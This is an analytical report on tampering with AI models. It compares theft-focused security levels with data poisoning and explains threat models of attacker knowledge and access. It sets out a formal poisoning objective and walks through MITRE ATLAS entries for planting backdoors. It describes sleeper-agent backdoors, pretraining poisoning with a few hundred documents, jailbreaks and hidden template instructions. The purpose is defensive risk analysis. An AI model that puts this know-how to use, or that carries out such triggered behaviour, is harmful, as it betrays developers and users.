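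This limit also matters for companies' safety policies. By early 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had published voluntary frameworks that tie safety requirements to a model's capabilities and risks. Nevo and colleagues noted that such frameworks often defined their levels by the attackers a model should withstand, but had not yet set out concrete security measures. They offered SL1 to SL5 as a rough blueprint for those measures, and stressed that the levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that meets SL3 has good reason to think its weights are safe from theft by criminals and insiders, but it cannot conclude from this alone that the same people would be unable to tamper with its models.

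### From a grade for theft to a grade for tampering

A security team could use one grade for both theft and tampering if the same systems protected the weights and everything a tamperer would alter, writing to those systems were at least as hard as reading from them, and nobody could alter a model from outside the company. Anyone too weak to steal a model would then also be too weak to tamper with it.

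Some of the same systems guard against both theft and tampering. Someone who steals an engineer's password or exploits a flaw in the company's software may be able to change files as well as copy them. Nevo and colleagues cite a breach at Google in which, according to the headline of a 2010 *Wired* report, the hackers had been able to alter source code. They also describe flaws in Ray, a software framework used by many leading AI companies, that allowed attackers to compromise models as well as reach sensitive data. A theft grade is therefore a reasonable first estimate of how hard it would be to break in to change the finished weights or the training software.

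Training data may have weaker protection than model weights. Nevo and colleagues advise companies to keep weights in a few places, reduce the number of people with access, and have those people work through an interface that makes copying difficult. This is practical because most work with a model does not require unrestricted access to its weights. But the people who write, rate and correct training examples have to be able to change them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that one company may protect different assets to different levels, for example by defending its weights against OC4 attackers and its research secrets only against OC2. If training data also had weaker protection, an attacker well below OC4 could reach it.

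Writing to a model's weights is not always harder than reading them, because computer systems grant the two permissions separately. A thief who can read the weights must also get them out. A frontier model takes up terabytes of storage, which Nevo and colleagues consider an advantage for the defender because a large transfer is easier to notice or prevent.

An attacker does not need to take any data out to tamper with a model. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues totaled roughly two megabytes of text. At one megabyte per second, they would transfer in about two seconds, while a terabyte would take more than 11 days.

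A useful backdoor may need more text, but even the highest dose that Hu and colleagues used would take up only a few hundred megabytes. Defenders therefore lose most of the advantage they get from the size of the weights.

In other ways tampering is harder than theft. Someone who has stolen a model's weights can misuse the model immediately, with little more than knowledge of its architecture and the computing power to run it. A tamperer's change must survive the developer's later training and testing, which takes machine-learning skill. The OC definitions do not mention this skill. They cover expertise in information security and, at the state levels, in espionage and physical operations. A skilled machine-learning researcher with little money and no hacking experience would therefore rank at OC1.

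Someone outside the company can alter a model by publishing a web page that later ends up in its pretraining data, which requires neither hacking skills nor access to the developer. Writing and posting a few hundred documents could fit within the several days and $1,000 of OC1, so even attackers at the lowest level could do it. If the account of Pliny the Liberator's success with DeepSeek R1 is accurate, it did not require a crime syndicate or a state.

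An amateur would still have to get a chosen backdoor past the developer's filters and later training, but these obstacles depend little on the attacker's budget. An attempt is also cheap enough for many people to make, or for one person to repeat, so a score for a single operation is especially misleading here.

Outside attackers can also get in through software suppliers. Nevo and colleagues describe a 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models. The attacker replaced a component of its prerelease version with a malicious package, which took sensitive data from the machines that installed it. The aim was theft, but malicious code that reaches a developer's machines this way could also alter a model's training.

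### Which defences against theft also hinder tampering

| RAND measure | First appears at | Effect on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Login with more than a password, and access limited by role | SL1 | Helps if it covers training data and code as well as weights |
| Logs that nobody can edit afterwards | SL2 | Help investigators find out who made a change |
| Approval of sensitive actions by more than one person | SL3 | Helps against a lone insider if the rule also applies to changes in the data |
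| Comparison of systems with a trusted baseline | SL3 | Can expose altered software, but not poisoned text that the developer accepted as genuine |
| Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | SL4 | Almost none, because a tamperer sends data in |
| Confidential computing, which shields weights while a processor uses them | SL4 | Does not help if the model learned the backdoor in training |
| A completely isolated network for stored weights | SL5 | Keeps out remote intruders, but the developer may already have trained the model on poisoned text |

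The measures that still work against poisoning are mostly general ones, such as controlling who can reach a system, recording what they do and checking where software comes from. Most measures that protect only against theft appear at the upper levels, so moving from SL3 to SL4 may improve protection against theft much more than against poisoning. Some SL4 measures help with both, including stricter checks on software suppliers and a more advanced programme against insider threats. The experts argued heatedly about whether limiting the speed of outgoing data is worth the disruption to ordinary work, but such a limit would do little to prevent poisoning.

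Nevo and colleagues also list a few measures that act on the model itself. SL2 includes adversarial training, in which the developer adds examples of known attacks to the training data, and SL3 includes detection of adversarial inputs. Neither reliably defends against a backdoor, because the trigger can be an ordinary phrase that appears in no list of known attacks. Nevo and colleagues consider these measures less reliable than most of the others.

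The largest gap concerns training data. The benchmarks require companies to check their software and hardware suppliers, but the summaries of the five levels include no measures for checking where training text came from or what it contains. A company worried about tampering would have to add such checks itself.

### Secret methods and published ones

Besides weights, developers hold secret algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include ways of designing and training models, cleaning data at scale, and improving a model after its main training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same framework to these insights, drawing on 20 experts, half of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The researchers identified 44 attack vectors, 38 from the earlier framework and six new. They also defined five insight security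 levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to match the five levels of attacker.

Insights are much easier to steal than weights because many are small. Some of the most important could leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The experts judged several methods feasible even for OC1 attackers, including tricking staff, using exposed passwords and learning secrets from former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore emphasise compartmentalisation most, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2 this is an informal practice of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. ISL5 forbids remote work on protected insights, restricts travel and includes living quarters on site. Experts with a background in intelligence mostly thought advanced physical protection was essential against states, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted it was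 worth the cost.

Poisoned documents resemble insights more than weights in this respect, since the amount of material is small and many people could handle it. Yet RAND's newer study is also about secrecy, and it covers integrity only where it affects confidentiality. The study now lists data poisoning as an attack vector, but only as a way to steal. Security staff at frontier AI companies told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that they worried about a backdoor that would make a model copy secrets to a less secure place or hide them in its output. The researchers cite the sleeper agents study, in which the trigger was a change of year from 2023 to 2024, as evidence that such a model is possible.

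The scale is built on secrecy, so it has little bearing on published methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude general machine-learning knowledge that is public, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation. An attacker at any level of operational capacity can learn from a published paper how to poison pretraining data or train a sleeper agent, and stronger security at the laboratory that ran the experiment could not make the method secret again.

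Parts of the analysis still apply to published methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone who has the computing power, data and engineers to use it, or who can sell it to someone who does. A published recipe takes the same resources to use but has no resale value. They also ask how easily an insight transfers to other models and how long it stays useful, which are good questions about published attacks too. Trait transfer, for instance, depends heavily on a shared base model, and a new method of filtering data could make an older poisoning attack useless.

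Secrecy can also hinder tampering indirectly, even when the attack method is public. The insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want to protect include methods of selecting and cleaning training data, which can determine whether poisoned text gets through. An outsider who knows a poisoning method from the literature usually does not know the developer's filters or what training will follow. If an employee described them in conversation, the outsider could choose text more likely to pass the filters and test beforehand whether the backdoor survives similar training.

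## White-box and black-box threat models: grading attackers by knowledge and access

The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box describe how much an attacker knows about the target. They come from adversarial machine learning, whose threat models describe separately what the attacker can change. An attacker can also learn more about the target without gaining operational capacity. For example, an outsider who hears about a developer's data filters from a talkative employee gains no money, staff or hacking tools.

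### Goal, knowledge and capability

In 2004 and 2005, early researchers in the field showed that spammers could get past simple learned filters by changing a few well-chosen words while keeping the message readable. In this kind of attack, called evasion, the attacker changes the model's input but not the model itself. Interest grew sharply after 2014, when researchers found that changes almost invisible to people could make image-recognition networks misidentify objects. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from evasion and doesn't always suit tampering.

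*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of the field's first decade, describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be to violate integrity, availability or privacy. The attacker may target particular users or everyone, and may want a specific error or any error. The imagined intelligence officers who poison a coding assistant, for instance, want a specific error, insecure code, for a particular group of users.

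Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the target system. Capability is what the attacker can manipulate and within what limits. Some attackers can change only the inputs to a trained model, while others can also change its training data. As an example of the limits, someone disguising a malicious program has to keep it working, and someone poisoning web text has to write text that will get past a filter.

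### The three boxes

Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge into four components, written θ = (D, X, f, w). D is the training data, X is the set of features (the input properties the model uses), f is the learning algorithm, including the objective it minimises, and w is the model's learned parameters, or weights. A hat over a symbol means that the attacker has only an estimate of that component or a substitute for it.

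| Threat model | What the attacker knows | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | All four components | $(D, X, f, w)$ |
| Grey-box | Some of them, typically the features and the algorithm but not the data or the weights | $(\hat{D}, X, f, \hat{w})$ |
| Black-box | None of them exactly, though the attacker may be able to query the model | $(\hat{D}, \hat{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$ |

A grey-box attacker can collect data similar to the developer's and train a surrogate, a stand-in model for testing the attack. If the attacker doesn't know the algorithm either, they can choose a plausible one for the surrogate. Biggio and Roli still call this grey-box as long as the attacker knows the features.

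Vassilev and colleagues use similar definitions in the NIST taxonomy. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings of the training run). A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. The white-box category also includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows which defences the developer uses. For a poisoner, those defences would include the data filters.

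By these definitions, someone who downloads open weights is often only a grey-box attacker, because they have the weights and the architecture but not necessarily the training data. Vassilev and colleagues give this combination as an example of grey-box knowledge, though people commonly call it white-box access. Customers who fine-tune a commercial model through an API are also grey-box attackers, since they choose the last training examples without seeing the weights.

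Biggio and Roli point out that even attackers at the other end of the scale know something about the system. Anyone can see what task it performs and infer what kind of data its developer used. An outsider who wants to poison a chatbot can reasonably assume that the developer trained it on public web text, which may be enough to decide where to plant poisoned text.

### Why researchers test defences against the strongest attacker

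Real attackers rarely have white-box knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, because such attacks use only the interfaces available to ordinary users. The main reason to study white-box attacks is to find out how a system holds up in the worst case. If a defence survives an attacker with full knowledge, its developer does not have to guess how much real attackers know.

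Weaker tests have misled researchers before. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a learned detector of malicious PDF files. The most aggressive evasion strategy they could think of got only 0.025 per cent of malicious examples past one nonlinear version of the detector. They suggested that that version's complex mathematical transformation made it robust, but according to Biggio and Roli, the attack was suited to simpler, linear detectors.

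Biggio, Roli and their collaborators then designed an attack for nonlinear models. It changed the input step by step, following the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change alters the model's output most. This was enough to evade such models, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a similar failure on a larger scale. The researchers studied nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven. Some defences had made the gradient hard to use without making the model much harder to fool, so standard attacks failed but better ones succeeded.

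Vassilev and colleagues note that nobody has a mathematical proof of security for the learning algorithms in wide use. Confidence in a defence therefore rests on failed attacks, which are weak evidence if the attackers did not try hard or did not know how the defence worked. Likewise, a method that removes a backdoor planted by someone unaware of the method may not remove one designed to withstand it.

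A worst-case test shows how much damage is possible, but not how likely it is. Biggio and Roli recommend also testing a system against attacks of increasing strength and plotting the results as a curve. In poisoning, strength can be the number of poisoned examples. In the pretraining experiments, poisoning failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250, which gives two points on such a curve.

### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

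Biggio and Roli describe an attack as an optimisation: of all the manipulations available, the attacker chooses the one that best serves the goal, given what they know. For a backdoor planted through training data, the problem can take this form:

$$\max_{P \in \Phi,\ |P| \le k}\ \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} F\big(M_{w(P)}(\tau(x))\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad C(w(P)) \ge C(w(\varnothing)) - \varepsilon$$

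$$\text{where}\quad w(P) = \arg\min_{w} L(D \cup P,\ w)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $D$ | The developer's clean training data |
| $P$ | The poisoned examples that the attacker adds |
| $k$ | The largest number of examples the attacker can add |
| $\Phi$ | The sets of examples open to the attacker, such as text that would pass a filter |
| $L$ | The loss, a measure of the model's error that training tries to minimise |
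| $w(P)$ | The weights that result from training on the clean and poisoned data together |
| $w(\varnothing)$ | The weights that would result with no poison |
| $M_{w(P)}$ | The model with the weights $w(P)$, which turns an input into an output |
| $T$ | A set of test inputs, with $x$ as one of them |
| $\tau(x)$ | The input $x$ with the trigger added |
| $F$ | A score from 0 to 1 for how fully an output shows the behaviour the attacker wants |
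| $C$ | The model's average performance on ordinary inputs |
| $\varepsilon$ | The largest loss of ordinary performance the attacker will accept |

In the first line, the attacker chooses at most k examples that make the trained model misbehave as often as possible when the trigger is present. The middle line requires the model to perform about as well as an unpoisoned one on everything else. The last line describes the developer's training, which finds weights that fit all the data, including the poison. A more cautious attacker could also require that the bad behaviour almost never appears without the trigger, since a model can do well on ordinary tests and still occasionally behave in ways that expose the attack.

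In the gibberish experiments, k was 100, 250 or 500, τ added the trigger, and F would measure how garbled the output was. The researchers did not need to find the best P. Finding it for a large model would take an impractical amount of compute, because the attacker would have to train a model to see the effect of each candidate set. An attacker can instead test a few candidates on a small surrogate, or write some examples that seem likely to work.

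To predict w(P), an attacker has to know or estimate the clean data, the loss and the training procedure. Access determines k and Φ. A better-informed attacker can choose better examples but cannot add more than k of them, so complete knowledge of the model achieves nothing if k is zero.

The formula covers only one training run, but most developers train a model further before release. Fendley and colleagues represent any later change to the model by a function δ, and measure persistence as the attack's success rate on the changed model. An attacker who wants the backdoor to survive should therefore optimise for δ(w(P)) rather than w(P). But the developer may not have chosen δ by the time the attacker has to place the poison.

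### What an attacker can control

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities for predictive AI (systems that classify things or predict values) and four for generative AI, which includes language models. Three capabilities appear on both lists.

| Capability | Listed for | What the attacker does | Use in tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Both | Inserts or changes training examples | Plants the behaviour |
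| Model control | Both | Changes the model's parameters | Plants the behaviour in the copy under the attacker's control |
| Query access | Both | Sends inputs and receives outputs | Can test for a backdoor or set it off |
| Source code control | Predictive | Changes the learning code or a library it uses | Plants the behaviour through the training software |
| Label limit | Predictive | Poisons examples without controlling their labels | Restricts the attacker to correctly labelled examples |
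| Testing data control | Predictive | Changes the inputs to a finished model | Can supply the trigger |
| Resource control | Generative | Changes documents or web pages that the model reads in use | Can supply the trigger |

The label limit is really a handicap. It describes poisoners who have to work with examples that a human checker would consider correctly labelled.

These lists do not rank the capabilities or record how much the attacker controls, so an attacker who poisons one web page and an attacker who controls a tenth of the training set both count as having training data control.

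The generative list omits source code control, although Vassilev and colleagues discuss the risks that AI developers inherit from software suppliers. Someone who used only that list to look for ways to tamper with a language model could overlook the training software.

Vassilev and colleagues describe only backdoors, among attacks on predictive AI, as requiring control of both training and test data, because the attacker has to plant the trigger and later supply it. With a language model, the attacker may not need access after training, because the trigger can be a common phrase that ordinary users will type or a date that will eventually arrive.

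Fendley and colleagues developed a more detailed threat model, specifically for the poisoning of language models, from a systematic review of 65 papers. It describes each attack by four specifications, the choices an attacker makes:

| Specification | The attacker's choice | Fixed version | Version based on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison set | Which examples to poison | All texts that contain a certain name | All texts about political issues |
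| Trigger | What sets off the behaviour | A meaningless string such as "cf" | A particular style or sentence structure |
| Poison behaviour | What the model then does | Gives one chosen label or inserts one word | Writes something insulting or politically slanted |
| Deployment | What the attacker supplies to the victim | – | – |

Deployment covers whether the attacker supplies poisoned data for the victim to train on or a model that is already poisoned. It also covers whether the attacker uses a trigger. Without one, the model misbehaves on some naturally occurring kind of input, such as questions about a certain politician. Behaviours based on meaning are more worrying for language models. In one study that Fendley and colleagues review, 100 to 500 politically slanted answers in the fine-tuning data were enough to bias a model, and the bias spread to topics beyond the examples.

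The threat model also contains six metrics: the attack's success rate, the model's performance on clean inputs, the attack's efficiency, its persistence, its stealthiness, and whether a person would agree with the labels on the poisoned examples. When Fendley and colleagues define these mathematically, they use separate metrics for how well the poisoned data and the poisoned model avoid detection, which brings the total to seven.

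They measure efficiency against the poison rate, the poisoned share of the training data. For pretraining, results from Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned documents is a better measure. A fixed number of documents makes up a smaller share of a larger data set, so an attack could seem more efficient as the data set grows without getting any easier for the attacker.

Efficiency gives some indication of the resources an attack takes, and persistence and stealthiness bear directly on whether it survives. But no metric covers how the attacker would get poisoned data or a poisoned model to the victim, or what they would gain. Of the 65 papers, 35 deal with persistence against defences, but only 23 deal with persistence through further fine-tuning, which many models undergo even when nobody suspects an attack.

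### Knowing a model and being able to change it

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, separate what an attacker knows or can observe from what the attacker can alter. They add that research papers tend to treat both as present or absent, whereas companies grant different levels of access to employees, clients and the public. Even a simple division into high and low shows that neither property implies the other:

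| | Cannot change a model that others use | May be able to change a model that others use |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows little about the model** | An ordinary chatbot user | Someone who publishes poisoned web pages |
| **Knows a great deal about the model** | Someone who downloads open weights | An engineer who works on the model's training |

An attacker who poisons web pages may not know the model's size, architecture or even its name, since the developer may not have begun work on it. This attacker's knowledge is about as black-box as it can be, but they still add to the model's training data if the developer collects the poisoned pages. Someone with open weights can inspect every parameter and compute any gradient, but can alter only their own copy.

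The white-, gray- and black-box categories rank the danger of evasion attackers reasonably well. Users can often submit inputs, so how well they can fool a model depends largely on what they know about it. For tampering, write access matters more than knowledge. Ranking tamperers by knowledge alone would place someone who can change only a private copy of the model, and is therefore harmless, above someone who can poison its training data through the web.

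Knowledge and access can still affect each other. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of data sets published as lists of web addresses. The list shows an attacker which domains to control, and the attacker may be able to buy some of them and replace their content before a developer downloads it. Conversely, someone with query access can learn more about a model from its answers.

The two properties also tend to interest different professions. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) draws on user studies to contrast cybersecurity professionals, who see data mainly in terms of access levels, authorisation and integrity, with machine-learning professionals, who see it as a resource for analysis. A team drawn from only one of these groups might examine only part of the table.

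### When knowledge of the base model decides the outcome

An attacker can often evade a model with only approximate knowledge of it. Biggio and Roli report that attacks designed on a surrogate model were also likely to work on the target, even when the two models were trained on different data. Hiding a model's weights therefore gives only limited protection against evasion.

Trait transfer depends much more on similarity between the models than evasion does. In the trials by Tang and colleagues, transfer was far weaker when teacher and student shared a design but differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data. So a surrogate that works well for evasion may be nearly useless as a teacher.

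The attacker needs the student's starting weights, which do not fit neatly into Biggio and Roli's four components because their w refers to the weights after training. An attacker who knows the student's architecture, algorithm and training data might still build a poor teacher by starting from different weights. Another attacker might know only that a company built its product on a certain open model, but that could be enough, because the attacker can download the model and train the teacher from it.

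If the base model is private, an outsider would first have to steal its weights, so protection against theft also hinders tampering. Even then, knowing the base model does not give the attacker access to the developer's training data.

### How closely the threat models match practice

Practitioners have long complained that the attackers in academic papers do not resemble the ones they meet. At a research seminar in July 2022, attendees from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), several participants then searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or computing gradients.

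*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* also uses data from a cybersecurity company's working detector of phishing sites, fake web pages that trick people into giving away information such as passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers had known for decades. The paper comes with screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

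This is good evidence that crude methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones, because the sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. A fully successful attack would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues are suitably cautious about whether real attackers compute gradients, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)".

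In a 2021 competition, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit their solution, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their expertise in the subject. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of how much time and skill an attack takes.

Apruzzese and colleagues then reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 88 concerned adversarial machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. The researchers argue that threat models should include both money and effort and describe whole systems. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, and a spammer has to get past all of them. They also see value in defences that stop only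 attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common, even though these defences would rate poorly in worst-case testing.

Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed people who worked with AI in industry about who could reach their data and models, and 271 answered at least part of the anonymous questionnaire. The researchers compared the answers with the assumptions behind six well-studied kinds of attack. All six were possible in some settings, but papers often assumed the attacker had more access than most companies allow.

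| Question | Research papers | Survey respondents |
|---|---|---|
| How much training data can a poisoner alter? | 10 to 30 per cent in 13 of 16 papers, and more in the other three | 10 to 30 per cent was the least common share of data from public sources |
| How much can someone planting a backdoor alter? | 10 to 30 per cent in 20 of 32 papers, and less in the other 12 | 6.6 per cent said outsiders could access the final training data |
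| Does the victim fine-tune a model from somebody else? | Yes in 12 of the 32 backdoor papers | 48.1 per cent did |
| Does the attacker have white-box access for evasion? | A common assumption | Possible for 4.1 per cent, against 34.6 per cent for black-box evasion |

Among respondents who kept their final data closed, about half used no public data, but 10 per cent took more than three-quarters of their training data from public sources, where an outsider might alter it before collection. The high rate of fine-tuning on other people's models gives attackers another way to tamper, because someone who supplies a poisoned model doesn't need access to the victim's data.

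Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their survey's respondents described their own systems, that many worked in Europe, and that they could report only the routes they knew about. The sample is also a poor guide to the developers of large language models. More than half of the respondents worked with inputs of at most about 1,000 features, and the researchers did not recruit people who used only tools such as ChatGPT. Companies in the survey with more mature AI work tended to use less public data, whereas leading language-model developers depend on enormous amounts of it.

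Research on language models has since answered part of the criticism. In their main pretraining experiments, Souly et al. and Hu et al. poisoned far less than a tenth of the data, which is more realistic for an outsider. But both teams added the poison themselves, so the assumption about access remains.

Other recent papers make the same complaint. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites earlier findings that most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the complaint to network intrusion detection systems. Attackers there cannot see the model's gradients, and the systems do not take queries from outsiders, so the paper treats simple changes made blindly as the most practical attack. It argues that resource-intensive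 defences against gradient-based attacks therefore bring little benefit. This argument depends on the model staying private, so it would not apply to a product built on open weights.

Evidence of real poisoning is limited. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed practitioners and found that both evasion and poisoning had occurred in practice, including incidents that the media had not covered and that a search of public reports would miss. However, some well-known "real-world" attacks were carried out by researchers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews such cases, most of them from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and identifies some in which academics attacked a real or realistic system without malice. These attacks were technically possible, but it was unclear who else would have a reason to carry them out.

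## MITRE ATLAS: cataloguing techniques and the evidence for them

Most of those cases come from MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) catalogue. ATLAS divides attacks into steps and gives each step a name, a number and a label for the evidence behind it.

### Tactics, techniques, case studies and mitigations

According to CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS*, MITRE built ATLAS with Microsoft and other contributors. The catalogue began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and took its present name in 2021. MITRE (2023) says in a fact sheet that it modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions.

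ATLAS has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is one of the attacker's intermediate goals, such as getting into a system or avoiding detection. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and many techniques have narrower sub-techniques. A case study describes the techniques that somebody used in a particular incident or exercise, and a mitigation is a defence.

| Kind of entry | September 2025 | August 2026 |
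|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques and sub-techniques | 112 | about 170 |
| Case studies | 33 | 57 |
| Mitigations | 26 | 35 |

The 2025 figures come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and the 2026 figures from EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), a guide by a company that certifies security professionals. MITRE's newest data file, numbered 2026.07, includes a sub-technique dated 31 July, so the total may now be slightly higher.

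The catalogue has grown quickly because companies that use AI have contributed to it. A project with 16 member companies, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens, helped produce more than 45 techniques and 20 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). MITRE now publishes updates monthly. Many of the new entries concern AI agents, mostly as targets of attacks.

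In the 2026.07 file of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), 14 of the 16 tactics correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a stand-in model or poisoning the target. AI Model Access ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the place where its data is collected. This tactic therefore combines what an attacker knows with what an attacker can change, which Grosse and colleagues treat separately.

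### One attack through the catalogue

Suppose an outsider wants to plant a backdoor in a model that other people use, and starts by reading the research. The main steps appear in MITRE's file as follows:

| Step | ATLAS entry | Maturity label |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what kind of AI the target uses | Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000) | Demonstrated |
| Look up known weaknesses of such models | Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis (AML.T0001) | Demonstrated |
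| Obtain attack code that someone else has written | Adversarial AI Attack Implementations (AML.T0016.000) | Realized |
| Or develop an attack, for example from a paper | Adversarial AI Attacks (AML.T0017.000) | Demonstrated |
| Try the attack on a stand-in model | Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005) | Demonstrated |
| Poison the target's training data | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Realized |
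| Or alter a model directly | Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) | Realized |
| Reach victims who build on the altered model | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003) | Realized |

In the early steps, attackers use published research. MITRE notes that papers often describe a method in enough detail for others to reproduce it, which also lets an adversary implement it. RAND's levels don't cover this kind of know-how.

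ATLAS also describes the routes into a model more fully than the threat models of adversarial machine learning do. Its entry on supply chains has separate sub-techniques for hardware, software, data, models, container registries (stores of packaged software) and the tools that AI agents use. A company can use this list to check each route. Hardware has the lowest label, Feasible, while four of the others are labelled Realized.

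The catalogue is less helpful on what happens after the attacker has reached the model. Insert Backdoor Trigger, the entry for setting off a planted behaviour, applies only to predictive AI and describes adding a signal to the model's input. It therefore leaves out language models whose ordinary users supply the trigger. MITRE notes that poisoned behaviour may persist after the poisoned data is gone, but the entries on poisoning do not cover whether that behaviour would last through a developer's later training, which decided the outcome in many of the sleeper agent experiments.

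### Three labels for evidence

MITRE added the maturity labels in September 2025 and defined them by "the level of evidence behind the technique's use". A technique is Feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting. It is Demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised mock attack) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system. It is Realized if a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

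These labels do not measure difficulty. Reading a journal article is probably the easiest step in the attack, yet MITRE labels the sub-technique for it, Journals and Conference Proceedings, as Feasible, likely because attackers seldom leave a record of what they read. Some much harder steps are labelled Realized because investigators found traces of them.

The labels also don't show how often a technique is used. Under MITRE's definition, a single incident is enough for Realized, however old it is. Each technique also has a single label across all the kinds of AI it covers. Training Data Poisoning covers predictive, generative and agentic AI, so readers could apply a label based on an attack on a malware detector to chatbots.

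The ATLAS entry for existing attack code is labelled Realized. The research libraries it lists as examples are CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and FoolBox, which are best known for evasion attacks. The entry also includes tools not designed for attacking AI. The label is therefore good evidence that attackers use other people's code, but no evidence that anyone has used code from a model organism study against a real model.

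### Malicious code and changed behaviour

Manipulate AI Model is Realized, but Poison AI Model, the sub-technique for changing a model's weights, is only Demonstrated. The difference comes from how much the broader entry includes. MITRE lists four sub-techniques under it:

| Sub-technique | What the attacker changes | Maturity label |
|---|---|---|
| Poison AI Model | The weights, directly or through training | Demonstrated |
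| Modify AI Model Architecture | The model's structure, for example by adding a layer | Demonstrated |
| Embed Malware | The model's file, by hiding malicious code in it | Realized |
| Modify Prompt Construction Logic | The templates and settings that prepare text for the model | Demonstrated |

Embed Malware is the only sub-technique labelled Realized. Some model files can contain program code as well as weights, and the code runs when someone opens the file. In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported finding such files on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and MITRE has a case study on them. Such incidents are enough to explain the broader entry's label, but they may not be the only reason for it, because MITRE sometimes gives a technique a higher label than any of its sub-techniques.

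Hiding malware in a model file is very different from altering the model's weights. The malware takes over the computer that loads the model, but the model's answers may not change. Writing it takes conventional hacking skills and no knowledge of training. A scanner can look for code in a model file, and a file format that stores only numbers cannot contain any. Neither helps against a backdoor in the weights, because altered weights are also just numbers. Malware that does not change the model's behaviour is not model tampering in the sense used here, although an intruder could use the infected machine to tamper with other models.

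The same ambiguity affects the supply-chain entry for models, which is also labelled Realized. MITRE writes that attackers can compromise a downloaded model with traditional malware or with techniques specific to AI. Malware incidents could account for the labels on both entries, so the labels alone do not show that criminals already change models' behaviour and pass the altered models on to victims.

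Modify Prompt Construction Logic, which MITRE added in July 2026, falls between the two. A model's file may include a template that arranges the user's words and the developer's instructions before the model processes them. An attacker can edit the template to add hidden instructions that alter the model's behaviour without changing its weights. This takes far less machine-learning expertise than training a backdoor, but the change disappears if the next developer replaces the template.

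Another Realized entry, LLM Jailbreak, covers models whose weights somebody has altered to stop them refusing requests, as well as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. MITRE notes that people share these altered models on public sites. People who download a model advertised as uncensored know what they are getting, so this is misuse rather than tampering. ATLAS also uses "poisoning" for attacks on an agent's memory, the tools it uses and the documents a model looks up. Like prompt injection, these attacks do not change the model's weights.

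### Why data poisoning has the higher label

MITRE labels Training Data Poisoning as Realized but gives Poison AI Model a lower label. This seems odd, because successfully poisoning training data produces a poisoned model, and MITRE even lists training on poisoned data as one way to poison a model. The labels make more sense if the two entries roughly follow the distinction Vassilev and colleagues draw between data poisoning and model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model.

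The definition of Training Data Poisoning is also very broad. It covers adding or removing examples, changing their labels and manipulating user feedback, whether the aim is to plant a hidden backdoor or to make the model worse. The entry cites no incident, so the justification for its label has to come from the case studies, at least two of which would support it.

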